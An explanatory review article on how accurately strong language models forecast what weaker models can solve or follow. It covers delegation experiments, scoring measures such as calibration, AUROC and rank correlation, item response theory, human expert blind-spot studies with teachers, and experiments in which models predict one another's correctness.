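# How well strong AI models predict what weaker models can understand

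## What is being predicted and how accuracy is measured

Systems that combine several large language models often rely on the most capable one to judge the rest. A strong model may choose which tasks to give a cheaper helper, write out reasoning for a less capable checker, or pick the examples on which a smaller model will train. To do any of these jobs well, it must predict what the weak model can do. "Strong" and "weak" here describe how two models compare on the task in question. These predictions also matter for scalable oversight, the methods by which weaker judges supervise more capable systems, because a judge can only check what it can follow. Human experts face a similar problem with novices, and psychologists call the difficulty of setting aside what one knows the curse of knowledge.

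*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol as a coding agent, a language model that calls tools such as a file search or a test runner in a loop until it finishes a task. GPT-6.1-Sol could hand parts of its work to MiniCPM5-2B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. On 50 long programming tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol solved 29 without the helper and 22 when it could delegate whatever it liked. With a short instruction to keep the main coding work and delegate only legwork, such as searching the code and running tests, it solved 30. With a much larger helper of 27 billion parameters and no such instruction, it solved 28, close to its solo score. This pattern suggests that GPT-6.1-Sol overrated the small helper, which had solved none of the 30 tasks it was given to do alone. However, 50 tasks is a small sample, and vague briefs or too much trust in the helper's reports would also lower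 the score.

A lead model can also delegate too little. Arya and Jain (2026), in *Partial Routing*, measured how well a lead model and a cheaper worker each handled recurring subtasks, then put advice based on those measurements into the lead's prompt. On ViBench, where agents build web applications, the lead scored 70.2 alone, 75.6 when it delegated on its own judgement and 78.5 with the advice. The advice raised the number of hand-offs across 30 builds from 12 to 29. The worker was as good as the lead at page markup and environment setup, but about two points worse out of ten at backend logic and verification. On a second benchmark, of command-line tasks, the advice raised the pass rate from 54% to 61%. The lead reached 59% with just a list of subtasks and no worker, so better planning may explain much of that gain.

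Neither experiment asked the lead model for an explicit forecast. Scoring its judgement directly requires one, and a forecast needs a definite target.

### Three meanings of "can understand"

The simplest thing to predict is whether the weak model solves an item (a single question or task) without help. The pass rate measures this as the share of the model's attempts that are correct.

A weak model's ability to follow an explanation can differ greatly from its ability to solve the problem alone. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models the written reasoning of stronger ones on AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students. Qwen3-0.6B solves 15.6% of these problems by itself. Given the full reasoning, the weaker models' accuracy was on average within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger models'. Some of this is copying. When a weak model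 had to answer immediately from part of the reasoning, 94.5% of its first correct answers came only at or after the point where the text stated the solution. But when it could continue reasoning from the fragment, 88% came before that point, although it would have solved some of those problems anyway. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) turn this procedure into a measure called transfer utility by showing a weak model longer and longer portions of a strong model's reasoning and recording how often it reaches the right answer from each.

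"Understanding" can also mean learnability, or how much a model improves after training on given material. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained models on either long or short worked solutions to the same mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 27.0 on five benchmarks after training on the long solutions and 34.2 after the short ones. Qwen2.5-32B did better with the long solutions, averaging 73.0 compared with 59.3 for the short ones. A teacher model's ability is also a poor guide to how well its students learn. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers of 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than one of 32 billion. So a small model may be able to follow a chain of reasoning to the right answer, but that reasoning may still be poor material to train it on.

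A strong model could be good at forecasting one of these and bad at the others. The measures below use unaided solving as the example, but they also apply to success after reading an explanation. Learnability is an amount of improvement, so the natural test is whether the forecast correctly ranks the training materials by how much they improve the weaker model.

### Scoring a forecast on ten items

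In a hypothetical example, a strong model estimates the chance that a weak model will get each of ten items right. The weak model then tries each item twenty times.

| Item | Forecast | Pass rate over 20 attempts | First attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 100% | right |
| B | 90% | 90% | right |
| C | 80% | 50% | wrong |
| D | 70% | 85% | right |
| E | 65% | 75% | right |
| F | 55% | 70% | right |
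| G | 50% | 40% | wrong |
| H | 40% | 30% | wrong |
| I | 35% | 55% | right |
| J | 20% | 5% | wrong |

The forecasts and the pass rates both average 60%, but that match alone is weak evidence of accuracy. Reversing the order of the ten forecasts, so that J gets 95% and A gets 20%, would leave the average exactly right but give the lowest forecasts to the items the weak model handles best.

**Calibration** is how closely predicted chances match observed success rates. The five highest forecasts average 80%, and the weak model's first attempt succeeds on four of those items. The other five average 40%, and it succeeds on two. Grouped this way, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, though with five items in a group that could easily be luck.

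**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the forecasts, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. The first attempts contain six successes and four failures, which makes 24 success-failure pairs. The success had the higher forecast in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. All six misordered pairs involve item C, which the strong model overrated, or item I, which it underrated.

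**Rank correlation** compares two complete orderings, here the items ranked by forecast and by pass rate. The usual version is Spearman's rho, which runs from -1 to 1. Item C is third by forecast and seventh by pass rate, a difference of 4. Item I is ninth by forecast and sixth by pass rate, a difference of 3. Five other items differ by one place, and three have the same rank in both orderings. The squared differences add up to 16 + 9 + 5 = 30, and for ten items without ties rho = 1 - (6 × 30)/(10 × 99) = 0.82. With the reversed forecasts, rho would be -0.82 and the AUROC would be 0.25.

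Forecasts can rank tasks well and still be poorly calibrated. If every forecast in the table were halved, AUROC and rho would not change, but the strong model would predict an average score of 30% for a model that scores 60%. *DARE* (2026), a system that predicts how hard software repair tasks will be for coding agents, had its best rank correlation (0.621) and its largest average error in predicted failure rates (0.254) on the same one of four held-out benchmarks. A lead model can pick the three easiest subtasks for a helper from the ranking alone, but it needs accurate probabilities to decide whether the helper is good enough to use at all.

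Luck also limits how accurately anyone can forecast a single attempt. Someone who knew the exact pass rates in the table and always predicted the more likely result would be correct on 75% of single attempts. Real agents show about this much randomness. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) analysed repeated runs of two Llama models on 522 software issues and attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue.

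### Why the strong model's own experience is a poor guide

Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, places test-takers and items on a single scale. Its one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, gives the chance of a right answer as

P = 1/(1 + exp(-(ability - difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%. Take a weak model of ability -1, a strong model of ability 3, and two items of difficulty -1 and 1. For the weak model on the harder item, ability minus difficulty is -2, and 1/(1 + e²) is about 0.12. The other three cases work the same way:

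| | Item of difficulty -1 | Item of difficulty 1 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model (ability -1) | 50% | 12% | 38 points |
| Strong model (ability 3) | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

The weak model answers one item correctly about half the time and the other almost never. Both are easy for the strong model. Its failures would show which item is harder, but they are rare. If it tries each item once, it gets both right 86% of the time, so its results are usually the same for both.

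If the strong model used its own success rates as forecasts for the weak one, the forecasts would be 48 percentage points too high on the easier item and 76 points too high on the harder one. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) shows that under the Rasch model this error is largest for items whose difficulty is halfway between the two models' abilities, which here is difficulty 1. The error approaches zero for items so easy that both models succeed or so hard that both fail.

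*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model as an actor, which attempts an item, from a model as an observer, which rates how hard the item is for others. The formula allows a model that finds an item trivial as an actor to still correctly predict, as an observer, that the item is hard for a model of ability -1.

The one-parameter formula assumes that every model finds the same items hard, so the better it fits, the less an observer has to know. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted it to the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks, and the fitted values separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.937 on those same results. In the repeated runs that Shi and Assunção analysed, the difficulty of the issue explained 53% of the variation, while one model's strengths on particular issues explained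 only 4.6%. Those runs covered only two older models from one family, so they don't establish whether the pattern holds more widely. If it does, a strong model mainly needs to know how hard the item is for models in general and how able the weak model is overall. The formula also makes some answer patterns unlikely, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, and person-fit statistics measure how unlikely they are.

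### What a forecast has to beat

An AUROC or a rank correlation means little without a comparison, and three baselines cost little thought.

In the ten-item example, guessing the average, 60%, for every item gets the average exactly right but has an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score measures how much item-by-item forecasts improve on that guess. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. On the first attempts, the flat forecast scores 0.240 and the strong model's forecasts score 0.194. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) also use a rescaled version, Winkler's score, on which guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. They trained simple predictors for 41 language models, using the text of the questions. Most did about as well as guessing, and only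 a few got near an AUROC of 0.7 or a Winkler's score of 0.15.

When a study pools results from several weak models, a predictor that only guesses averages can score well. Krsteski and Meyer gave every task the same difficulty and still got an AUROC of 0.715, because knowing which agents were stronger was enough to raise the score. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.806, even though this method cannot distinguish between two tasks from the same benchmark. An AUROC of 0.8 on pooled results may therefore reflect no information about individual items.

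Surface features such as length are the next baseline. They are weak predictors, and their correlation with difficulty changes sign between datasets. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated item difficulties from the results of thousands of language models. The length of the correct answer had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.56 on MATH (competition problems) and -0.28 on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many subjects). In Krsteski and Meyer's data, the length of the task description reached only 0.086. A slightly better shortcut is to look up similar past questions and see which models got those right. According to *The Routing Plateau* (2026), trained routers, programs that choose a model for each query, are hardly better than this lookup at ranking the models that will be correct. Wang and colleagues tested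 six commercial routers and found none that beat a random choice between two good models at the same cost.

The hardest baseline to beat is running the weak model itself. One trial attempt helps only a little. In the ten-item example, the result of one attempt matches the result of the next 68% of the time, against 60% for always guessing "right". Repeated attempts reveal the pass rate. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. Scoring each run by its task's observed failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.900 over all 20 runs but 0.500 within either task, because every run of a task gets the same score. Results from other models can also be used in place of the weak model's own. Shi and Assunção scored each software issue by how many of 16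 models failed it, and that score reached an AUROC of 0.92 on runs of seven other models.

Someone has to grade the answers from trial runs, and open-ended tasks may have no answer key. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, avoid the need for grading by sampling the weak model one or more times and estimating how often the strong model would give a different answer, with a correction for how often the strong model disagrees with itself. This works better the more often the strong model is right. Trial runs also use many more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than forecasts do. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that ten runs on each of 100 agent tasks would use roughly 100 million tokens, compared with 4 million for a prediction from the task descriptions. A strong model's forecast can therefore be less accurate than trial runs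 and still be worth using, if the savings from skipping the runs outweigh the harm from its mistakes.

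## How well human experts judge what novices find hard

Teachers and examiners predict what students will find hard as part of their jobs, and researchers have been checking those predictions for decades. In some studies, experts rank problems by difficulty. In others, they estimate a number, such as the share of students who will succeed, which also tests their calibration.

### Algebra teachers and story problems

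Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, asked 67 mathematics teachers to rank 12 problems from easiest to hardest for their own students. The problems came in six types, all built on the same calculation. In one story problem, the student has to find a waiter's hourly wage, given that he multiplies it by the 6 hours he worked, adds $66 in tips and gets $81.90. A "word equation" describes the same steps without the story, and the plain equation is x × 6 + 66 = 81.90. These three types count as algebra because the unknown comes at the start. The other three types are arithmetic and reverse the steps, so the student only has to calculate (81.90 - 66)/6.

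Nathan and Koedinger took the students' actual results from two earlier tests at an urban high school, one with 76 students and one with 171. All the students were taking a first algebra course or had finished one the year before.

| Problem type | Teachers' average ranking (1 = easiest) | Solved by the 76 students | Solved by the 171 students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic, equation | 1 | 53% | 56% |
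| Arithmetic, word equation | 2 | 67% | 74% |
| Arithmetic, story | 3 | 73% | 80% |
| Algebra, equation | 4 | 37% | 29% |
| Algebra, story | 5 | 59% | 60% |
| Algebra, word equation | 6 | 54% | 48% |

The teachers knew that algebra is harder than arithmetic. Their ranking matched that of the larger group of students on eight of the nine pairs of an arithmetic type and an algebra type. But they were wrong about format, matching the students on only one of the six pairs that differ only in format. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, is 0.2 for the six averages. Nathan and Koedinger report a tau of 0.61 and conclude that the teachers predicted much of what makes problems hard. Koedinger and Nathan published the full student results in 2004. Slides from a 2012 talk by Koedinger show that, averaged over arithmetic and algebra, students solved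 70% of story problems, 61% of word equations and 42% of equations.

The students' written work helps to explain the gap. On more than half of the algebra stories, they worked backwards from the total, subtracting the tips and then dividing by the hours. This method and guess-and-test were right about 70% of the time, while manipulating symbols was right about half the time. Students left 30% of the algebraic equations blank. Many students never wrote an equation for the story, but to someone who starts by writing one, the story looks like the same problem with an extra step.

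Knowing the research literature did not help much. Nathan and Koedinger also surveyed 35 mathematics education researchers from an online group about algebra teaching. Only 23% of the researchers consistently ranked equations as the hardest format, compared with 12% of the teachers.

One weakness of the comparison is that the teachers, who worked in cities, suburbs and rural areas, ranked the problems for their own students, while the results came from a single school, so some teachers may have been right about their own classes. A second survey makes it harder to explain the whole result this way. For *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development*, also from 2000, Nathan and Koedinger surveyed 105 elementary, middle and high school teachers, and the high school teachers predicted worst. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) gives the figures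 for two of the groups. The 30 middle school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, ranked the six types with a tau of 0.733, and the 39 high school teachers with a tau of 0. With only 15 pairs, a few swaps change tau a lot, but the difference is still large, and the less expert group did better.

Middle school teachers' better predictions could be explained just as well by their daily contact with younger students as by their weaker mathematics. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert Blind Spot Among Preservice Teachers*, studied 48 people training to teach. Those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems, regardless of their programme or what they planned to teach. This suggests that the difference comes from mathematical knowledge rather than from years spent with one age group.

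### Forecasts that are too high

When experts estimate novices' performance as a number, they usually overestimate it. In a 1990 experiment at Stanford University, Elizabeth Newton asked one person to tap out familiar songs and another to name each song from the taps alone. The tappers expected listeners to name half of the songs. Listeners named 2.5%, according to SUE Behavioural Design's *Curse of knowledge at work*, because they heard only knocking while the tappers heard the tune in their heads. Tappers greatly overestimated how many songs listeners could recognise from so little information, but listeners named too few for the experiment to show whether tappers knew which songs were easier.

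In a 1999 study that the training company OpenSesame describes on its blog, Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would need to learn basic mobile phone tasks, such as saving and erasing voicemail. The most experienced people underestimated the time by the most, and those with a moderate amount of experience came closest. Hinds then ran a second study in which she controlled how much practice people got, and again the more expert people predicted worse. To improve the predictions, she had some participants recall their own time as beginners and others read a list of problems that beginners run into, but neither made the experts' predictions much better.

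Paying people for accuracy doesn't remove the error either. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber introduced the phrase "curse of knowledge" in a 1989 paper, which the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) summarises. One group of participants forecast companies' earnings from older data. A second group saw the actual earnings and then predicted the first group's forecasts. The second group earned more if they ignored the actual earnings, but their predictions were still biased towards those figures. When the informed participants traded with each other in a market, prices were about half as biased as individual judgements.

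In schools the errors are smaller. In *Expert Blind Spot in Pre-Service and In-Service Mathematics Teachers* (Hellmann and Nückles, 2013), 34 trainee teachers and 13 experienced ones solved mathematics tasks and then estimated how many students in an imaginary class of 30 would solve each. The study compared these estimates with the results of real ninth-graders. On ordinary textbook tasks, the trainees overestimated the success rate by 16 percentage points and the experienced teachers by about 6. On tasks redesigned to help beginners, the trainees overestimated by 7 points and the experienced teachers were almost exactly right. Classroom experience seems to help, but with only 13 experienced teachers the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

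All of these studies compare people who already differ in what they know, or tell some people an answer once. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) followed the same people as they learned. In its first experiment, 131 university students went through a set of 40 trivia questions three times. Each time they answered a question, they saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. A separate group of 100 students supplied the true percentages, which averaged 44%.

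| | Round 1 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants' own score | 43% | 88% |
| Average overestimate of others | 9 points | 12 points |
| Correlation between estimates and true percentages | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Learning the answers made the participants slightly worse at judging both the level and the order. Most of the overestimate was already there in the first round.

A second experiment withheld the answers to half the questions. The overestimate grew only for questions whose answers participants saw, but participants also ranked those questions by difficulty more accurately than the others. Tullis and Feder suggest that seeing the answer helps people judge difficulty, since a question is probably easy if its answer is a famous name.

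### How accurate experts can be

Studies of the curse of knowledge are designed to find errors, so they give a one-sided picture of expert judgement. *Accuracy of Teachers' Judgments of Students' Academic Achievement* (Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller, 2012) combined 75 studies that compared teachers' judgements of their students with the students' test results. The average correlation was 0.63. But most of this research measures how well teachers tell stronger students from weaker ones, which they can judge from months of homework and marks. This doesn't show that they can tell harder questions from easier ones. Teachers could also overestimate every student without lowering the correlation.

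Students seem to learn more when their teacher knows which mistakes they tend to make. Sadler, Sonnert and colleagues (2013), in *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning in Middle School Physical Science Classrooms*, gave the same 20 multiple-choice questions to 181 teachers and their 9,556 students. Teachers answered each question and picked the wrong answer they thought students would choose most often. On questions with one very popular wrong answer, classes improved much more when the teacher could predict that answer than when the teacher knew only the right one. On the other questions, knowing the right answer was enough. The study did not assign teachers to classes at random, and teachers who know the common mistakes may be better teachers in other ways. But teachers who were better overall should have had an advantage on every question, not mainly on those with a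 popular wrong answer.

Examination boards rely on judges' item-by-item forecasts when they set pass marks. In the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971, each judge pictures a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates that candidate's chance of getting each item right. If a judge gives three items 90%, 60% and 30%, the candidate's expected score is 1.8 out of 3. The pass mark is the average of the judges' expected scores.

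Errors that cancel out do not change the pass mark. If the true chances were 80%, 60% and 40%, the judge would have been wrong about two of the three items and still arrived at 1.8. But if judges rate every item 10 percentage points too high on a 100-item exam, the pass mark is 10 marks too high and some candidates who deserve to pass will fail. Good calibration therefore matters more for this method than good ranking.

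Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty*, tested whether judges can make the estimates the method requires. They asked 26 teachers to estimate how their own students would do on each item of a district science test, first as a whole group and then for the borderline students alone. Unlike most examination judges, these teachers knew the students personally. Their estimates were not very accurate for either group, and they were worse for the borderline students, on whom the method depends. Perhaps a typical student is easier to picture than one at a particular level. Many testing bodies now add a second round in which judges see how real candidates did on the items and can change their estimates.

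### Why experts misjudge

Researchers disagree about the cause, and the four main explanations call for different remedies.

The first explanation is that people know others lack a piece of information but can't keep it out of their judgement. The experiment by Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber fits this well. Tullis and Feder tested the explanation by comparing how closely participants' estimates followed their own success and speed on each question with how well that success and speed predicted what other people knew. If the problem were suppressing their own knowledge, participants should have relied on their own experience more and more heavily relative to how well it predicted others' knowledge. They relied on it too heavily in the first round, but as they learned the answers, their reliance fell faster than its predictive value. Tullis and Feder conclude that learners run out of good clues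 about other people, and that suppression is not the main difficulty. However, their measure covers only success and speed, so it would miss other parts of a person's experience, such as a general feeling that the answer is obvious.

Failing to set aside a known fact may also bias people less than psychologists first thought. In a 2007 study by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, adults read about a girl who puts her violin in a container and leaves the room. Someone then moves it. Readers who knew where the violin had gone thought it somewhat more likely that the girl would look there. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the test in seven experiments with much larger samples. They found the bias again but estimated it at less than half the original size. The test involves only one fact in one story, so it doesn't show that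 errors about the difficulty of algebra or mobile phones are equally small.

A second explanation is fluency, meaning that experts judge how easy a task is by how easy it feels to them. The best evidence comes from Hellmann and Nückles, who redesigned tasks with features such as angles printed next to the relevant part of the diagram. Students solved 51% of the redesigned tasks and 44% of the ordinary ones. The trainee teachers, who didn't need the help, found the redesigned tasks slightly harder to work through. They wrongly predicted that fewer students would solve the redesigned tasks (58%) than the ordinary ones (60%). In both groups of teachers, the estimates followed their own sense of difficulty more closely than the students' results. A strong model does the same thing when it uses its own success rate to forecast a weak model's.

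The third explanation is automated skill. With practice, a series of deliberate steps becomes a single action, and experts can no longer list the steps. Nathan and colleagues cite studies in which people talk while they work, and experts report less of their thinking than novices do. Automated skill could explain why Hinds's participants gained nothing from recalling their time as beginners, since people can't recall steps they no longer notice.

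Finally, experts may hold a wrong theory of how people learn their subject. Failed suppression can't explain the algebra results, because teachers know how to solve all six types of problem. Fluency might explain them, if equations feel quicker to teachers. But the teachers' ranking also closely matched the order in which their textbooks introduced the material (tau = 0.867). The high school teachers explained that equations are "pure math" and that stories need translating first. Nathan and Koedinger think teachers may have absorbed this view from the textbooks, although teachers and textbook writers could also share it for some other reason.

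Nathan and colleagues find the same pattern outside algebra. In the "New Math" movement of the 1950s, American mathematicians rebuilt the school curriculum around set theory and number theory, the foundations of university mathematics, and many students and teachers could not follow it. They also cite Pamela Grossman's study of six English teachers who all knew literature well. Asked to choose books for an imaginary ninth-grade class, the three without teacher training picked 72% from the literary canon, while the three with training picked 78% from fiction written for teenagers. Six teachers are too few to prove much, and teenagers don't always learn more from a book they like. Still, the mathematicians and the untrained teachers both organised their subject in a way that made sense to someone who already understood it, which is a different problem from being unable to ignore a known answer.

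The causes of experts' errors probably differ from task to task. Fluency, or failure to suppress their own knowledge, would mostly make experts overestimate novices, while a wrong theory of what novices find hard leads them to rank problems in the wrong order. Ranking errors are harder to correct, because lowering every estimate by the same amount doesn't change the order.

### What has helped experts do better

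Tullis and Feder review studies in which researchers tried to reduce the bias by warning people about it, telling them to take the other person's point of view, or paying accountants to ignore what they knew. None of these methods reduced it.

Teaching people about novices has worked better. In *How pedagogical content knowledge sharpens prospective teachers' focus when judging mathematical tasks*, Brunner, Obersteiner and Leuders (2023) gave 30 trainee teachers a three-hour lesson on students' typical mistakes with graphs, such as reading a graph of a roller coaster's speed as a picture of the track. They compared these trainees with 19 who had no lesson. After the lesson, trainees focused more on the part of the graph that misleads students and were better at explaining why a task is hard. In the eye-tracking data, people who looked longer at that part also judged difficulty more accurately.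 Brunner and colleagues cite an experiment by Ostermann (2018) in which this kind of knowledge improved judgements of which tasks are harder.

This fits Tullis and Feder's view that experts mainly lack information about other people. It seems to conflict with Hinds, whose list of beginners' problems did not help, but Brunner's three-hour lesson provided much more than a list and tied mistakes to visible features of each task. Hinds also asked for times rather than comparisons, and someone can know what goes wrong without knowing how many minutes it will take. Even with a complete list of difficulties, an expert may not know how much each one matters. Nicchiotti and Spagnolo (2025) found that teachers and students name the same sources of difficulty in mathematics questions but weight them differently.

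### What carries over to language models

A strong language model has no memory of being a weak one. This may not matter much, since recalling their own early days did not help Hinds's experts. The model has also been trained on more text by and about novices than any human teacher has seen, including homework questions, wrong answers on forums and research on common misconceptions.

So far there is only limited evidence that models can judge what novices find hard. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) had GPT-4.1, now an old model, predict whether chemistry students would get the next step of a problem right. It gave them a 69% chance on average, but they succeeded about 36% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.53, hardly better than guessing. With more detail about the problem and the student's earlier work, the AUROC rose to 0.57, but the average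 prediction also rose, to 83%. Borchers and colleagues attribute the results to training text written mostly by experts, which leaves out the hesitation and dead ends of real learners. They did not test this explanation by changing the training data, and all the student data came from ten people. The model's errors resemble the curse of knowledge in human experts, but may have a different cause.

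Experts' skills can become automatic and hard to explain, but this may be less of an obstacle for a model that can study their behaviour. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o conversations in which novice and expert tutors respond to children's mistakes in mathematics, and had it write down the steps the experts seemed to follow. People who had never tutored mathematics wrote replies closer in quality to the experts' when given these steps than when given a three-step method drawn from interviews with expert tutors. GPT-4o also wrote guidance without seeing the conversations, but the guidance that beat the experts' own account was the version based on them. The study concerns tutoring skill rather than forecasts of difficulty, but it shows a model recovering knowledge that experts have trouble putting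 into words.

Strong models could pick up a wrong theory of the subject because they learn from the same textbooks as teachers. Their training data probably also covers the expert blind spot, so they could repeat the finding about story problems when asked, but they might not apply it to new problems. Even a strong model that had learned exactly what ninth-graders find hard could be wrong about a small model. Students did well on story problems because they could reason about wages and tips without algebra, but a small model trained on large amounts of symbolic mathematics may well find the equation easier.

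Information about what novices get wrong improved teachers' judgments most, and it is much easier to provide for models. Unlike a class, a weak model with fixed weights can take the same test twenty times without learning from it, and a strong model can read every answer.

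## Predicting which questions another model will answer correctly

A direct test would name the weaker model, show the strong model one question at a time, and ask how likely the weaker model is to answer correctly, before the weaker model tries it. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) come close in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They had a stronger model make predictions about a weaker one question by question, but they trained it to do this instead of simply asking, and the two models were close in ability. Other experiments pair a strong model with a much weaker one but ask the strong one to predict the score on a whole benchmark, or the effect of a change to the prompt. Some show the strong model the weaker one's answer first. All of these experiments leave out part of the direct test, so their evidence is indirect.

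### Models that predict each other

In a cross-prediction experiment, model A predicts which questions model B will answer correctly, and researchers compare A's predictions with B's predictions about itself. If B's predictions are more accurate, B may have information about itself that A lacks. If A's are just as accurate, both models are probably relying on information available to an outsider. A good experiment has each model predict both itself and the other, because otherwise a model that is simply good at predicting could seem to have special insight into itself.

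Xiao and colleagues ran this grid with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen gets 83.5% right and Llama 78.3%, so Qwen is the stronger model here. They fine-tuned each predictor (trained it further) on about 10,000 questions, each labeled with whether the target model had answered it correctly, and tested it on about 3,500 others. The predictor was asked whether the target would be right, and the probability it gave to "yes" rather than "no" was its forecast. In one version the predictor saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the target's full response.

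| Predictor | Target | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly, and did so about as well as Llama predicted itself. On average, the AUROC was only about 0.01 higher when a model predicted itself. Smaller models gave mixed results. Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen2.5-7B better than Qwen2.5-7B predicted itself (0.751 against 0.719), but Llama3.1-8B predicted itself better than Qwen2.5-7B predicted it (0.728 against 0.703).

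An AUROC of 0.75 is enough to rank questions usefully, but these forecasts were no use as yes-or-no predictions. Qwen's predictions about Llama were 78.2% accurate, about the same as predicting that Llama would answer every question correctly.

Once the models could see the responses, Qwen judged Llama's answers far more accurately than Llama did. This advantage was larger for pairs of models further apart in ability. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, after training, correctly judged 83.1% of the 4-billion version's answers, while the smaller version correctly judged only 68.7% of its own.

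This pattern also appears without training. When Xiao and colleagues had five untrained models predict their own and one another's correctness, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for every target. Its AUROC was between 0.819 and 0.844 for the other four models and 0.794 for itself. The other four scored between 0.587 and 0.717 when predicting their own correctness.

### Marking an answer and knowing the answerer

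When a predictor can see the response, its task is closer to grading than to forecasting. A strong model that has the right answer only has to compare the response with it, which requires no information about the model that wrote the response. Xiao and colleagues also attribute Qwen's advantage to its greater knowledge of the subject.

Qwen was better at judging Llama's answers than its own, which fits this explanation. A model tends to rate its own answers as correct even when they are wrong. Qwen can often correctly answer the questions Llama gets wrong, so it can catch those mistakes more easily.

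In a second experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the combined results of eight models to predict whether an answer was right, given the question, the letter chosen and the name of the model that chose it. Without the name, its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, but its AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, so it could still rank answers by how likely they were to be right almost as well. The full text of a response helped more than the letter alone, so the way a model phrases an answer also carries some information about whether it is right.

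These results are encouraging for using a strong model to review a helper's finished work, but much less relevant to using it to predict whether the helper can do the work. Having the right answer helps with grading, but prediction requires judging whether another model can find that answer, which is where the curse of knowledge would appear. Qwen's greater knowledge gave it almost no advantage in prediction.

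### A shared sense of difficulty

Models can predict from the question alone whether another model will answer correctly about as well as they can predict their own success, so they may all be using a general idea of which questions are hard. Moran and Whiting (2026) tested this in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* by asking 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, then checking whether they could.

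For each benchmark, they also picked a model with middling results (two models for SQuAD) and asked it the same thing 20 times. They took the share of "yes" replies as the model's own confidence and compared it with pooled confidence, the average of one yes-or-no reply from each model.

| Benchmark | Model being predicted | AUROC, its own confidence | AUROC, pooled confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
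| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MATH (competition problems) | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |

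The other models' pooled confidence predicted the target's success better than the target's own confidence did in six of the seven comparisons, and practically tied in the other. This was even though each model had judged only whether it could answer the question itself, not whether GPT-4o or Claude 3 Haiku could. Part of the advantage probably comes from averaging, because different models make different errors, while one model asked 20 times repeats its own. Still, pooled confidence never scored above about 0.75, and on legal questions it was close to guessing.

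Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, separate knowledge of models in general from knowledge of one model. They measured how 12 models behave on nine evaluations, then had the models predict those measurements. One evaluation covers ability in different subjects. After allowing for measurement noise, only about 4% of the variation between subjects was specific to one model, so a forecaster could have predicted almost all of it by knowing which subjects models in general find hard. A given model's results correlated at 0.83 with the average results of the other models.

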